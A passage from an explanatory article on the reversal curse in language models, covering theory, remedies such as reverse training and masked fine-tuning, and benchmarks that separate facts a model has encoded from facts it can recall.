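Questions without answer options are scored by how many words of the correct answer appear in the reply, and the results show the usual reversal curse. On questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%, the model did well in both directions if it had learned the facts name first, but little better than guessing if it had learned them description first. In the second case, it could usually name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly, but struggled to choose the same name from a list of four.

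Lin and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to start recall from names. Suppose a model has learned that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" and is then given a multiple-choice question about the film's director, with her name among the four options. The model can start from each name, recall facts in the direction it learned them, and choose the name that fits the film. If the model instead learned the facts with the description before the name, starting from the names retrieves nothing useful.

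To test this explanation, the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. For the invented celebrities, between 70% and 100% of these facts had a name as their subject, depending on the model and the question. For real celebrities, at least 90% did in models without the fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model, Llama 2 13B, had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the piece and chose him.

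Written steps may not reflect what happens inside the model, so Lin and colleagues also estimated how strongly attention to each part of the prompt affected the answer. In the middle and later layers of two Llama 2 models, names affected the answer more than descriptions did, whether the names were nearer to the answer or further away. The cause of this preference is unclear. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of 3 did not remove it, and the researchers did not establish whether leading commercial models share it.

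They take the multiple-choice results as evidence that models can understand that "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent, and that the reversal curse is more likely a failure of backward recall. The results with the fact in the prompt fit this explanation. But choosing correctly from a list doesn't show that a model can recall the name from the description alone, and the description-first results show that a wrong choice doesn't prove the model lacks the fact.

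### Running the test

These results suggest a procedure for testing facts in both directions, preferably with several dozen facts of the same kind:

1. Write a direct and a reverse question for each fact. Swapping the two entities is not enough, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, because the relation must change with them. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes a question about Pfeiffer's son.
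2. Make sure that each question has only one correct answer, or accept all the correct ones. Other bands may also have played their first show at the Boardwalk, so a question about Oasis may need a date.
3. Match how rare the answers are. Use pairs in which both entities are about equally well known, or include equal numbers of facts with the famous entity first and with the famous entity second.
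4. Ask the two questions in separate conversations, several times each, with the same settings and the same rule for success. The answer must not appear anywhere in the prompt. For the celebrity test, Berglund and colleagues recommend minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents', since a shared surname gives half the answer away.
5. Compare the probability of the correct answer with that of a random answer of the same kind.
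6. Repeat the reverse question with the fact in the prompt, among other facts of the same kind, so that copying the nearest name isn't enough.

The comparison in step 5 can mislead if the model favours one name whatever the question, as may have happened with Tom Cruise. The remedy is to take two people, with names n and n′ and descriptions d and d′, and calculate

D = [log P(n | d) − log P(n′ | d)] − [log P(n | d′) − log P(n′ | d′)]

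If training has made n ten times as likely after every description, both brackets grow by the same amount and D does not change. D is positive only if, on balance, the names are more likely after their own descriptions than after each other's. Its average over many pairs should be near zero if the model has no link from descriptions to names. The calculation needs the model's probabilities, which developers of commercial models often withhold. A tester without them can instead count how often each name appears in answers to its own question and to the other person's, but will miss a link too weak to affect the sampled answers.

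## Why learning one direction does not teach the other

Suppose a text names a person, a, and then a film, b. There are two ways to write the probability of that pair:

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a) = p(b) · p(a | b)

A left-to-right model that trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" has to predict the name and then, from the name, the title. Training therefore adjusts p(a), the probability of the person, and p(b | a), the probability of the film given the person. The question "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" depends on p(a | b), the probability of the person given the film, which the model never had to estimate.

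In principle, the probability of the name a given the film b follows from Bayes' rule, p(a | b) = p(a) · p(b | a) / p(b). But to use the rule, a model would have to work out how strongly each possible name predicts the film, and ordinary training does not teach it to do this in a forward pass that starts from the film. A multiple-choice question makes this easier by supplying the names to compare.

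### A model with three entities

A toy model reads one of three entities, A, B or C, and predicts the next. For each input, it has a row of three scores called logits, one for each possible next entity. The probability of each next entity is e raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these exponentials across the row. All the logits start at zero, so every probability starts at 1/3.

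Now train the model once on "A then B". The usual loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −log p(B | A). One step of gradient descent changes each logit in A's row by

η × (target − probability)

where the target is 1 for B and 0 for A and C, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 3, the logit for B rises by 3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2, and the other two fall by 3 × 1/3 = 1:

| Input | Logit for A next | Logit for B next | Logit for C next |
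|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of B after A is now e² / (e² + 2e⁻¹), or about 0.91, while the probability of A after B is still 1/3. More training on the same pair pushes the first number towards 1 and leaves the second unchanged, because the loss does not depend on B's row.

B's column in the table contains evidence about the reverse direction. It shows that the model gives B a probability of 0.91 after A, and 0.33 after either B or C. If all three entities are equally common as inputs, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.33 + 0.33), or about 0.58, that A came before B. Someone with the whole table could calculate this, but the model cannot because it only ever reads along a row.

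### From the table to a transformer

A transformer uses the same weights for all inputs, so a change that makes B more likely after A could also change what the model predicts after B. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the ‘Reversal Curse’ via Training Dynamics* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues asked whether this sharing is enough to teach the model to predict A after B.

They started with a model in which every token x has a fixed random vector with d numbers, and the logit for y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is the matrix of weights to be learned. If each vector had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, Θ would be exactly the table above. Random vectors overlap slightly, so training on one pair affects the others, but the overlap shrinks as d grows. The training data contained many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. For large enough d, Zhu and colleagues proved that with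 high probability

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where L(t) is the training loss at time t, L_rev(t) is the loss on the missing reverse pair, and ε can be as close to zero as one likes if d is large enough. Take ε = 0.01. When the training loss has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the reverse loss is still at least 95% of where it began. Seeing all the other pairs in both orders does not rescue the last one.

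They proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences such as "A → B". The probability of each trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of an untrained reverse answer never rises above 1/M for a vocabulary of M tokens, which is no better than a random guess. The proof assumes that each entity is a single token, that the weights start at zero and that the last token does not attend to itself. It also treats a product of several weight matrices as one matrix that training adjusts directly, which more or less turns the transformer back into a table with independent rows.

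These assumptions are strong, so the theory needs experimental support. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in only one order. After 3,000 passes through the data, the model had learned the trained sentences almost perfectly, but its predictions for the 60 missing reversals were no better than uniform guesses. The logits for those reversals had stayed close to zero, as the theory predicts.

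Ma and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion by changing the training data and keeping two of the weight matrices separate instead of merging them. Gradient descent then tends toward solutions in which the product of the two matrices has a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size. With forward facts alone, the correct name still gets the same score as every other candidate. But if the data also contain statements that map each entity to itself, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm gives the correct name a higher score. The proof requires the vector for "wife" to be the exact opposite of the vector for "husband", which is at best an idealisation of what a real model learns.

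Their method for Llama 3.2 1B, which raised reverse accuracy from near zero to about 50%, used three kinds of training question. For a couple called Alice and Bob, the questions asked for the name of Alice's husband (Bob, repeated six times), the wife of Alice's husband (Alice) and the name of Bob (Bob). The test asked for Bob's wife. A version that used the more natural statement "the name of Alice is Alice" never taught the reversal. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers and about 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, copying the name in the question and answering that Bob's wife is Bob. One-way learning is therefore not mathematically necessary for left-to-right models, but ordinary text rarely contains phrases like "the wife of Alice's husband".

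### Texts longer than two tokens

A text of D tokens has D! possible orders, and the probability of the text can be factored along any of them. For four tokens there are 24 factorizations, and left-to-right training fits one. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, in *The Factorization Curse* (2024), describe the reversal curse as one case of this wider problem. For an ordering σ of the tokens, the product

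∏ₜ p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(<t))

should be the same whichever σ one uses, since it is always the probability of the same text. A model has what they call the factorization curse if it gives a different product for an order other than the one it was trained on.

This account predicts that a model won't learn to answer reverse questions by also training on every text backwards, token by token. To answer them, it must predict the earlier part of a sentence from the later part while keeping the words of each name in their normal order. Token-reversed text instead teaches it to produce "Barrington Daphne" for "Daphne Barrington". Kitouni and colleagues tested this with artificial keys and values, each made of several tokens. An ordinary model retrieved 100% of values from keys and no keys from values, and adding token-reversed text to its training data changed neither score.

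The same account explains why the failure persists as training data grows. Common facts eventually appear in both orders, but a rare fact may appear only once in the whole corpus, and so in only one order.

A loss that always trained both directions would be a poor general remedy because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, it would also teach the model to write "tall is John" from "John is tall". Researchers have instead tried to train models to predict the earlier entity without damaging the models' ordinary language.

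### Training on reversed text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on each text twice, once as written and once with its parts in reverse order. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" might become "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother 's Tom Cruise". The model treats the reversed text much like a second language. It still reads from left to right, but it now has to predict Cruise's name from his mother's.

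The size of the parts matters, as the factorization argument predicts. On an artificial task, reversing text word by word gave 95.8% accuracy on held-out reversals when names had two words, but only 2.0% when they had five. Using software to detect names and keep them intact raised accuracy to 100% for every name length. Cutting the text at random into segments of up to k tokens and reversing their order takes less compute, and it also worked well when k was at least the length of the longest name.

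On the invented celebrities, Llama 2 7B's accuracy at naming a person from a description rose from 0% to 99% when random segments of the text were reversed during fine-tuning. When the training text put the description first and the question gave the name, the model had to reproduce the whole description, and the same method raised accuracy from 4% to 70%. Reversing the text while keeping only names intact gave 6% on this second task, because the descriptions were still scrambled.

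Reverse training helped less with real facts. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. The best reverse-trained model gave the right name at least once in ten tries for 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a standard model trained with the same amount of computation.

The main drawback of reverse training is that each text takes twice as much training, so with equal computation the model sees half as much distinct text. The random-segment version averaged 48.8% on a set of common benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for a standard model trained with the same computation and 47.5% for a standard model trained on the same text. Reversal therefore seems to do little harm, and even to help, when text is scarcer than computing power.

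Reversing the training text can also leave a model unable to name a person from a single detail. In a set of invented biographies, the name always came first and six details followed. Reversal puts the name last, so the model learns to predict it from all six details together, not from the birth date alone. A model trained with names kept intact during reversal produced the full name 99% of the time when given all six details, but 0% of the time when given only the birth date.

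Training on reversed text can also teach a model a false rule. In one test, Kitouni and colleagues trained a model on sentences with their entities swapped and did not mark the swap. The model treated a one-way relation as if it held both ways, so it gave the wrong entity 44% of the time. Adding markers around the reversed text removed the problem.

### Hiding words and predicting them

Another approach is to hide some words of a text and train the model to fill them in using the words on both sides. If the hidden words are a name at the start of a sentence, the model has to predict the name from the words that follow it.

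*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) isolates the effect of the training objective by changing it while keeping the model and data the same. The model, GLM, can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks. After next-token training on facts that gave each celebrity's name before the description, GLM identified none of the celebrities from their descriptions. After fill-in-the-blank training on the same facts, the 2-billion-parameter version was right 88% of the time and the 10-billion-parameter version 74%.

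Lv and colleagues then adapted the method to Llama, in which each token normally attends only to earlier ones. During fine-tuning they let tokens attend in both directions and hid 15% of them, but at test time the model worked in the usual way. Reverse accuracy rose from zero to 68% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 72% for the larger one. By default, half of the training steps remained ordinary next-token prediction, because a model trained only to fill blanks was bad at ending its answers. When that share was about a quarter, the smaller model's reverse accuracy reached around 80%. When the training text put the description first and the question supplied the name, the method barely changed exact-match accuracy, although it made the right description more probable. On reversed mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 5.3% to 6.5%.

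The share of hidden tokens matters too. When training always hides 15% of them, a long name is rarely hidden as a whole, so the model can often guess one part of it from another. Kitouni and colleagues instead picked a random share for each text, from none to all of its tokens, so that the model practised predicting every part of a text from every other part. On invented biographies, a model trained this way could give the correct full name from a birth date alone 68% of the time, up from zero. Reverse training had failed on that kind of question.

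The drawback is that predicting any part of a text from any other part is much harder than predicting the next word. Backward accuracy was still improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100%. On questions about real Wikipedia passages, a small model trained this way answered 7.9% of reverse questions correctly, compared with 4.3% for a next-token model of the same size and 5.2% for the far larger Mistral 7B. On forward questions it scored 11%, compared with 14% for the next-token model and 21% for Mistral 7B. All of these scores are low, and the training narrowed the gap between the two directions partly by reducing forward accuracy.

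Masked fine-tuning, which Pan and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no change to attention. As Coda-Forno and colleagues describe it, each training example contains a copy of the text with some words hidden, followed by the complete text, and only the complete text counts towards the loss. When the model reaches the name at the start of the second copy, it has already read the rest of the sentence in the first. Ordinary next-token prediction then trains it to produce the name from the description, though the model has to read every text twice.

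### Writing out the inferences

A model can reverse a fact that is in its prompt, so it can help write its own training data. Lampinen and colleagues put training documents in a model's prompt, have it draw inferences from them, and add those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then covers statements that the original documents only implied, including reversals. The researchers report better generalization on several of their datasets and on other benchmarks.

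The factorization argument explains why adding reversed statements to the training data should work, and also why it doesn't fix the underlying problem. Once the data includes "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington", training fits p(a | b), the probability of the name given the description. But the model still doesn't learn reversals that nobody writes out. Someone also has to decide which inferences to generate, and any mistakes made at that stage end up in the training data.

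### Predicting concepts instead of words

The remedies so far supply the missing prediction. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tried to change the model so that it would not need that prediction. They first removed names, representing each entity and each relation as a single unit with its own learned vector. They then trained an ordinary transformer on many facts in both directions and others in only one, and it learned to reverse the one-way facts. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 and was mostly higher when there were more entities to learn from.

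A transformer can learn reversal as a general rule when it has enough examples and each entity is one unit, which limits how far the proofs of Zhu and colleagues apply. But when Wang and Sun gave every entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy fell to 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth.

They suggest two reasons. A transformer builds a representation of a person in its lower layers when it reads the name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to write the name. Nothing in training forces the two to match, so what the model learns about Barrington as an answer need not be connected to Barrington as a subject. The other reason is interference between similar names. Suppose that α and β are the activations inside an MLP block for two names, and that a and b are the vectors the block produces for them. One training step of size η changes a by

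Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The last term comes from the other person's loss. The more the activations overlap, the larger α·β is, and the more learning about one Smith changes what the model has stored about another.

To deal with the mismatch, Wang and Sun trained the model to predict the vector that its own lower layers form for the answer, instead of the tokens of the answer's name. This is a form of joint-embedding predictive architecture. The model could then reverse many facts, but it did worse with more layers and when more entities shared a first or last name. Deep models scored close to zero once 20 entities shared each name. Replacing part of the lower layers with a memory that gives each name its own slot helped a great deal. The memory did not help a standard transformer, so interference cannot be the whole explanation.

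This is good evidence that the way a model represents entities contributes to the reversal curse. It is not yet a usable remedy, because the designers had to know in advance where each concept would appear in the text and assume that each name stood for a single concept. Real text has synonyms, pronouns and different people with the same name.

### One fact or two entries?

When a remedy enables a model to answer in both directions, the model may have stored one fact that it can use either way, or it may have stored a second fact. To find out which, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared three training objectives: standard next-token prediction, masked language modelling (which hid words and let attention run in both directions), and masked fine-tuning.

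Next-token prediction had left the models unable to reverse facts they had seen in only one order. For the other two objectives, the researchers repeated the training with one change. They never hid the source entity, the one that comes first in the fact, so the model never had to predict it from the rest. Reverse accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
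|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The columns are not a fair comparison of the methods, because on the last two datasets they used different models, BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). The most important result, in the final column, is that seeing both sides of a sentence at once did not help unless the model also practised predicting the source. If learning to predict B from A stored a fact that worked in both directions, it should have made the model somewhat better at predicting A from B.

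On the artificial relations, masked language modelling succeeded reliably only when training hid both the source and the target, but every version of masked fine-tuning that sometimes hid the source had some success.

The source may need to be a target somewhere in training, but not necessarily in the exact reverse question. Ma and colleagues' model never had to predict Alice from a question that mentioned only Bob, yet it learned to do so about half the time. It did have to give "Alice" as the answer to another training question, about the wife of Alice's husband.

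Coda-Forno and colleagues also recorded MLP activations in the models that had learned to reverse facts. They took them at the position where the model fills in the missing entity, once for the forward fact and once for its reverse, and averaged the cosine distance between the two over 20 facts. Cosine distance is zero when two vectors point the same way. In both kinds of model, the activations for the two directions stayed far apart. In the masked language model, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from an unrelated fact.

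Distance alone is weak evidence. The model is about to produce "A" in one case and "B" in the other, so the activations would probably differ even if both answers came from one stored fact. A second test looked for a consistent relationship between the activations for a fact and those for its reverse. In some models that represent words as vectors, the difference between "man" and "king" is roughly the same as the difference between "woman" and "queen". If a model had a general operation for reversing facts, the difference between a fact and its reverse might likewise be similar across facts. The researchers subtracted the activations for each reverse from those for the forward fact and trained a simple classifier to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts.

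After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish a reversal from a step to an unrelated fact. After masked language modelling, it mostly confused reversals with steps to another fact about the same source. The lack of a distinctive signature of reversal in either case, together with the zeros in the table, suggests that such a model holds two entries, one leading from A to B and another from B to A. That would fit the account of MLP blocks as key-value memories, in which a lookup runs only from key to value.

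The classifier was a logistic regression, which can detect only linear patterns, so it could miss a nonlinear mapping between a fact and its reverse, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge. The training result doesn't depend on the classifier, so it is better evidence that the model stores the two directions as separate entries. Someone testing a model may therefore find that it has one direction of a fact and lacks the other, even if it was trained to fill in blanks.

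### Learning the logic of a relation

Models may fail to reverse facts because they never learned the relations involved. If a model hasn't learned that "father" and "son" are inverses, its failure to reverse a fact about a father is weak evidence about how it stores facts. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tests this possibility by separating the meaning of the relation from the order of the names.

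For many invented families, the training text stated each relation both ways. For other families, it gave only one statement, such as "A is the father of B". Under the best training conditions, the models answered B more than 95% of the time when asked who the son of A was, even though the text never stated that B was the son of A. They inferred this from the other families, and did equally well with symmetric relations such as "friend". The usual gap remained when the question gave B and asked for A.

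The models could also apply the rule to people they had never read about. Given a prompt naming someone's father, they had to complete the matching sentence about the son. Accuracy was near zero with 2,000 training families and 95% with 10,000. Varied wording was just as important. With 10,000 families but only one arrangement of sentence patterns per family instead of ten, accuracy was 13.5%. Even models with two or three layers reached about 85% with enough data. Since the prompts contained the answer and very few other names, the models might simply have copied it, so these results are weaker evidence of understanding than those from the questions about A's son.

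These results fit with the two directions being stored as separate entries. A model that learns "A is the father of B" seems to store a link from A to B that it can use for both "father" and "son", but only when the lookup starts from A. So a model that fails to name B's father may still have the concept of a father and the fact itself, stored under A.

A diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one, had almost no gap between directions when trained on the same families, with reverse accuracy about 4 points higher on average. Its overall accuracy is not comparable with that of the other models because its fine-tuning method was still immature. However, the small gap is further evidence that the failure comes from left-to-right training rather than the logic of the relations.

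## Telling a missing fact from a failed recall

When researchers teach a model an invented fact, they know in which order the model read it. With a real fact and a commercial model, they can see only the model's answers. Calderon and colleagues designed their tests of encoding and knowledge for the second case. If a model can state a fact only inside the text where it probably learned it, they conclude that the fact is in its weights and that the problem is recall.

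### Five profiles

One of their examples is the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Cut the band's Wikipedia article just before Paterson's name, so that the text ends "along with bassist", and have the model continue it.
2. Show the same text, but replace the unfinished sentence with a question asking for the bassist's name. Developers train chat models to answer questions, and such a model may continue a sentence sensibly without ever giving the name.
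3. Without the article, ask two direct questions, whose answer is Bobby Paterson, and two reverse questions, whose answer is Love and Money. One question in each pair stays close to the article's wording, and the other sounds like something a user might type.
4. Repeat step 3 with chain of thought. Steps 1 and 2 are always done without it, because a model that reasons first might work out the name from other facts.
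5. Sample eight answers each time, leave out any that the grader can't mark, and compute the grade g = c / (c + i) from the numbers of correct (c) and incorrect (i) answers.

A grade above 0.5 is a pass. One pass with the article is enough for encoding, because a model is unlikely to keep producing Paterson's name unless its weights supply it, while a failure may only mean that the format confused it. Knowing the fact takes a pass on all four questions without the article, because knowledge is a claim about every reasonable way of asking, and a single question that the model usually gets wrong refutes it. Combining the results gives five profiles:

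| Profile | Encoded | Known without chain of thought | Known with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The table omits facts that a model knew directly without encoding them, which were fewer than 0.5% of the total. Calderon and colleagues attribute these cases to noise or grading errors.

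Here are some invented scores for the Love and Money fact:

| Task | Correct / incorrect | Grade | Grade with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the article | 3 / 4 | 0.43 | – |
| Question after the article | 7 / 1 | 0.88 | – |
| Direct, article's wording | 6 / 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Direct, everyday wording | 5 / 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Reverse, article's wording | 3 / 5 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Reverse, everyday wording | 4 / 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

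The model encodes the fact, because it passes one of the two tasks with the article. It does not recall the fact directly, because it fails both reverse questions (a grade of exactly 0.50 is not a pass). With chain of thought it passes all four questions, so the profile is recall with thinking. If one of the reverse grades in the last column were 0.40, the profile would be recall failure, even though the model reliably names the bassist when asked.

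### Results for 13 models

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 such facts. Each has the six tasks above and multiple-choice versions of the four questions. They ran it on 13 models from Google and OpenAI and graded about 4.5 million answers with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models:

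| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

The strongest models tested encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts when answering directly, and 11–12% even with chain of thought. In the Gemma family, the larger model encoded far more facts, but the share of recall failures was also higher.

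Chain of thought helped mainly with facts a model had encoded. In models with a trained thinking mode, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded.

Gemini 3 Pro encoded most rare facts but often failed to recall them directly. It encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of those from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited. Switching between the article's wording and everyday wording had no statistically significant effect on overall scores in any of 104 comparisons, although individual facts could still change from pass to fail.

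Direction mattered more. Among the facts it encoded, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%. It passed all four, which counts as direct recall, for about 65%. Out of every 100 encoded facts, it therefore failed only in reverse on about 18, only on direct questions on about 9, and in both directions on about 8. So around half of its direct recall failures occurred only in reverse.

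### How much of the gap comes from the rules?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions, so some gap between the two would appear even if the article made no difference. Suppose a model passes each task with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It passes at least one encoding task 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²) and all four questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). About a third of its facts would then count as encoded but not directly recalled, a share similar to GPT-5's, even though it answers questions as well as it completes articles.

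The same rules exaggerate the effect of rarity. If the pass rate falls from 0.95 for popular facts to 0.85 for rare ones, encoding drops by only two percentage points, while knowledge drops from 81% to 52%. This calculation overstates the problem because it treats results as independent, when a model that gets one question about a fact right will surely tend to get the others right. Even so, recall can't explain the whole headline gap.

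Calderon and colleagues also tried other pass marks. Encoding stayed close to its ceiling in the strongest models even when nearly every answer had to be correct, so these models were not barely passing the encoding tasks. A cleaner test of recall would compare the question that follows the article with the direct question in the article's wording. The two are almost identical and have the same answer, so any difference in results would come from the article.

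Comparing the two directions avoids this problem because each has two questions and the same rule applies to both. However, the encoding tasks require the same answer as the direct questions, so selecting encoded facts could bias the comparison in favour of the direct questions. Calderon and colleagues checked for this bias by including all facts, and reverse questions were still substantially harder.

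### Can the article give the answer away?

A model may complete an article correctly by guessing. Calderon and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen out completions that were too easy to guess, and gave it examples of what to reject and accept. In one example to reject, the text gave the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz shortly before the answer, "Iran". In one to accept, the text described a refurbished stadium in Athens and stopped before "first modern Olympics". They reasoned that Greece only hints at the Olympics and that the model must still know which Games the stadium hosted. But a model that had never read about this stadium might well guess correctly, so some of the facts counted as encoded may be guesses.

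Testing a model on facts that became true only after its training ended would show how often it completes a fact by guessing or inference, since it could not have recalled them. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) raises the related issue that completing a passage does not prove it was in the training data. This matters less here because a model that learned Paterson's name from another page still has the fact in its weights.

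The 95–98% figure is also based on unusually well-covered facts. Calderon and colleagues took them from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles and dropped a fact if a web search did not support a single answer. Even the least visited of these pages are probably better covered online than a small firm's history or a local court case. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not extend to other sources.

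### Answers a model can rank but does not produce

Another way to look for unrecalled facts is to supply possible answers and read the model's reaction to each. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer on a list with every incorrect one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The score can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors. Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than any score based on outputs.

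One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. The list had two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", and four incorrect ones, which made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by generation probability put three pairs in the right order, ranking them by the "True" score put five in the right order, and ranking them by the probe put all eight in the right order.

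The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's average K was higher than the best output score's by 14% in Llama 3 8B, 57% in Gemma 2 9B, and 40% on average across the three models. For 9% of questions, the model never generated the correct answer in 1,000 tries, but the probe ranked it above every incorrect one after the researchers added it to the list by hand.

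Some of those 9% may be luck. The Volvo list had six answers, and a random ranking would put the two correct ones on top one time in 15. Chance can't explain why the probe did better on average for every model and every type of question. But the probe learned from answers marked correct or incorrect, so it may have picked up clues unrelated to the particular fact.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how probe results can mislead. They asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" separated them with a score of 0.89, so most of the information that seemed hidden was already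 in the output. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

That problem doesn't affect *Inside-Out*, because a cut-off doesn't change how answers rank against each other. Their more relevant finding is that, when models wrote free answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes. *Inside-Out* would be more convincing if it included this baseline as a control. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites similar evidence that predictors trained on past answers from several models judge correctness about as well as probes made for one model.

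Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a smaller hint and needed no probe. They gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. For answers with at least two tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions, while a random first token made the models worse. The first token can greatly narrow the possible answers, and Sok and colleagues accept that a correction does not by itself show that the model encodes the fact.

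A control experiment compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that fit the same type of answer and had been about equally probable. The models continued the correct tokens more confidently, so they seem to have recognised them. But searching through possible first characters without using the correct answer helped little, because the models preferred their own wrong beginnings.

Training may make such answers easier to reach. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for correct answers it rarely produced made it recall them reliably. But the reward reveals which guess was right, so improvement on the rewarded questions could be new learning. Improvement on other facts would be better evidence that those facts were already in the weights.

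### Choosing from a list

When the models chose from four options, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude on Google's research blog that the "reversal curse is a recall problem."

A model can recognize a fact that it fails to recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model on a specialist domain cut its score on TriviaQA, which uses open questions, from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. These tests cover different facts, so the comparison is weak evidence at best. WikiProfile allows a better comparison because it tests the same fact in both formats.

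Choosing an answer from a list can be much easier than knowing it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) repeats an old criticism that multiple-choice questions test whether someone can rank or check answers rather than produce them. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a model picking "soda" because it is the only drink on the list. WikiProfile makes elimination harder by using options of the same type and on similar themes, but elimination still works on the Love and Money questions.

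The reverse question asks which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options. The direct question lists James Grant and Stuart Kerr as possible bassists, but both had been in Friends Again, so neither can be the person who joined its former members. A model that rules them out and guesses at random between the other two names each time would get at least five of eight answers right 36% of the time, compared with 3% if it guessed among all four. Showing the model the options without the question would catch some shortcuts, but not this one, because it depends on the question.

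### Is the reverse entry missing or out of reach?

Even if a model doesn't use elimination, the multiple-choice result does not show that it has stored the reverse link, from bassist to band. As with the invented celebrities, a model that has stored only the link from the band Love and Money to its bassist, Bobby Paterson, can go through the listed bands and choose the one whose bassist fits. That link is enough to answer both the direct and the reverse question, so we would expect similar scores on both even without the reverse link.

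Lin and colleagues' results suggest that models use this route, since the answer options helped only with facts learned with the name first. If the model had stored a two-way association and only needed a hint, the options should have helped whichever order it had learned. Llama 3 70B showed the same pattern.

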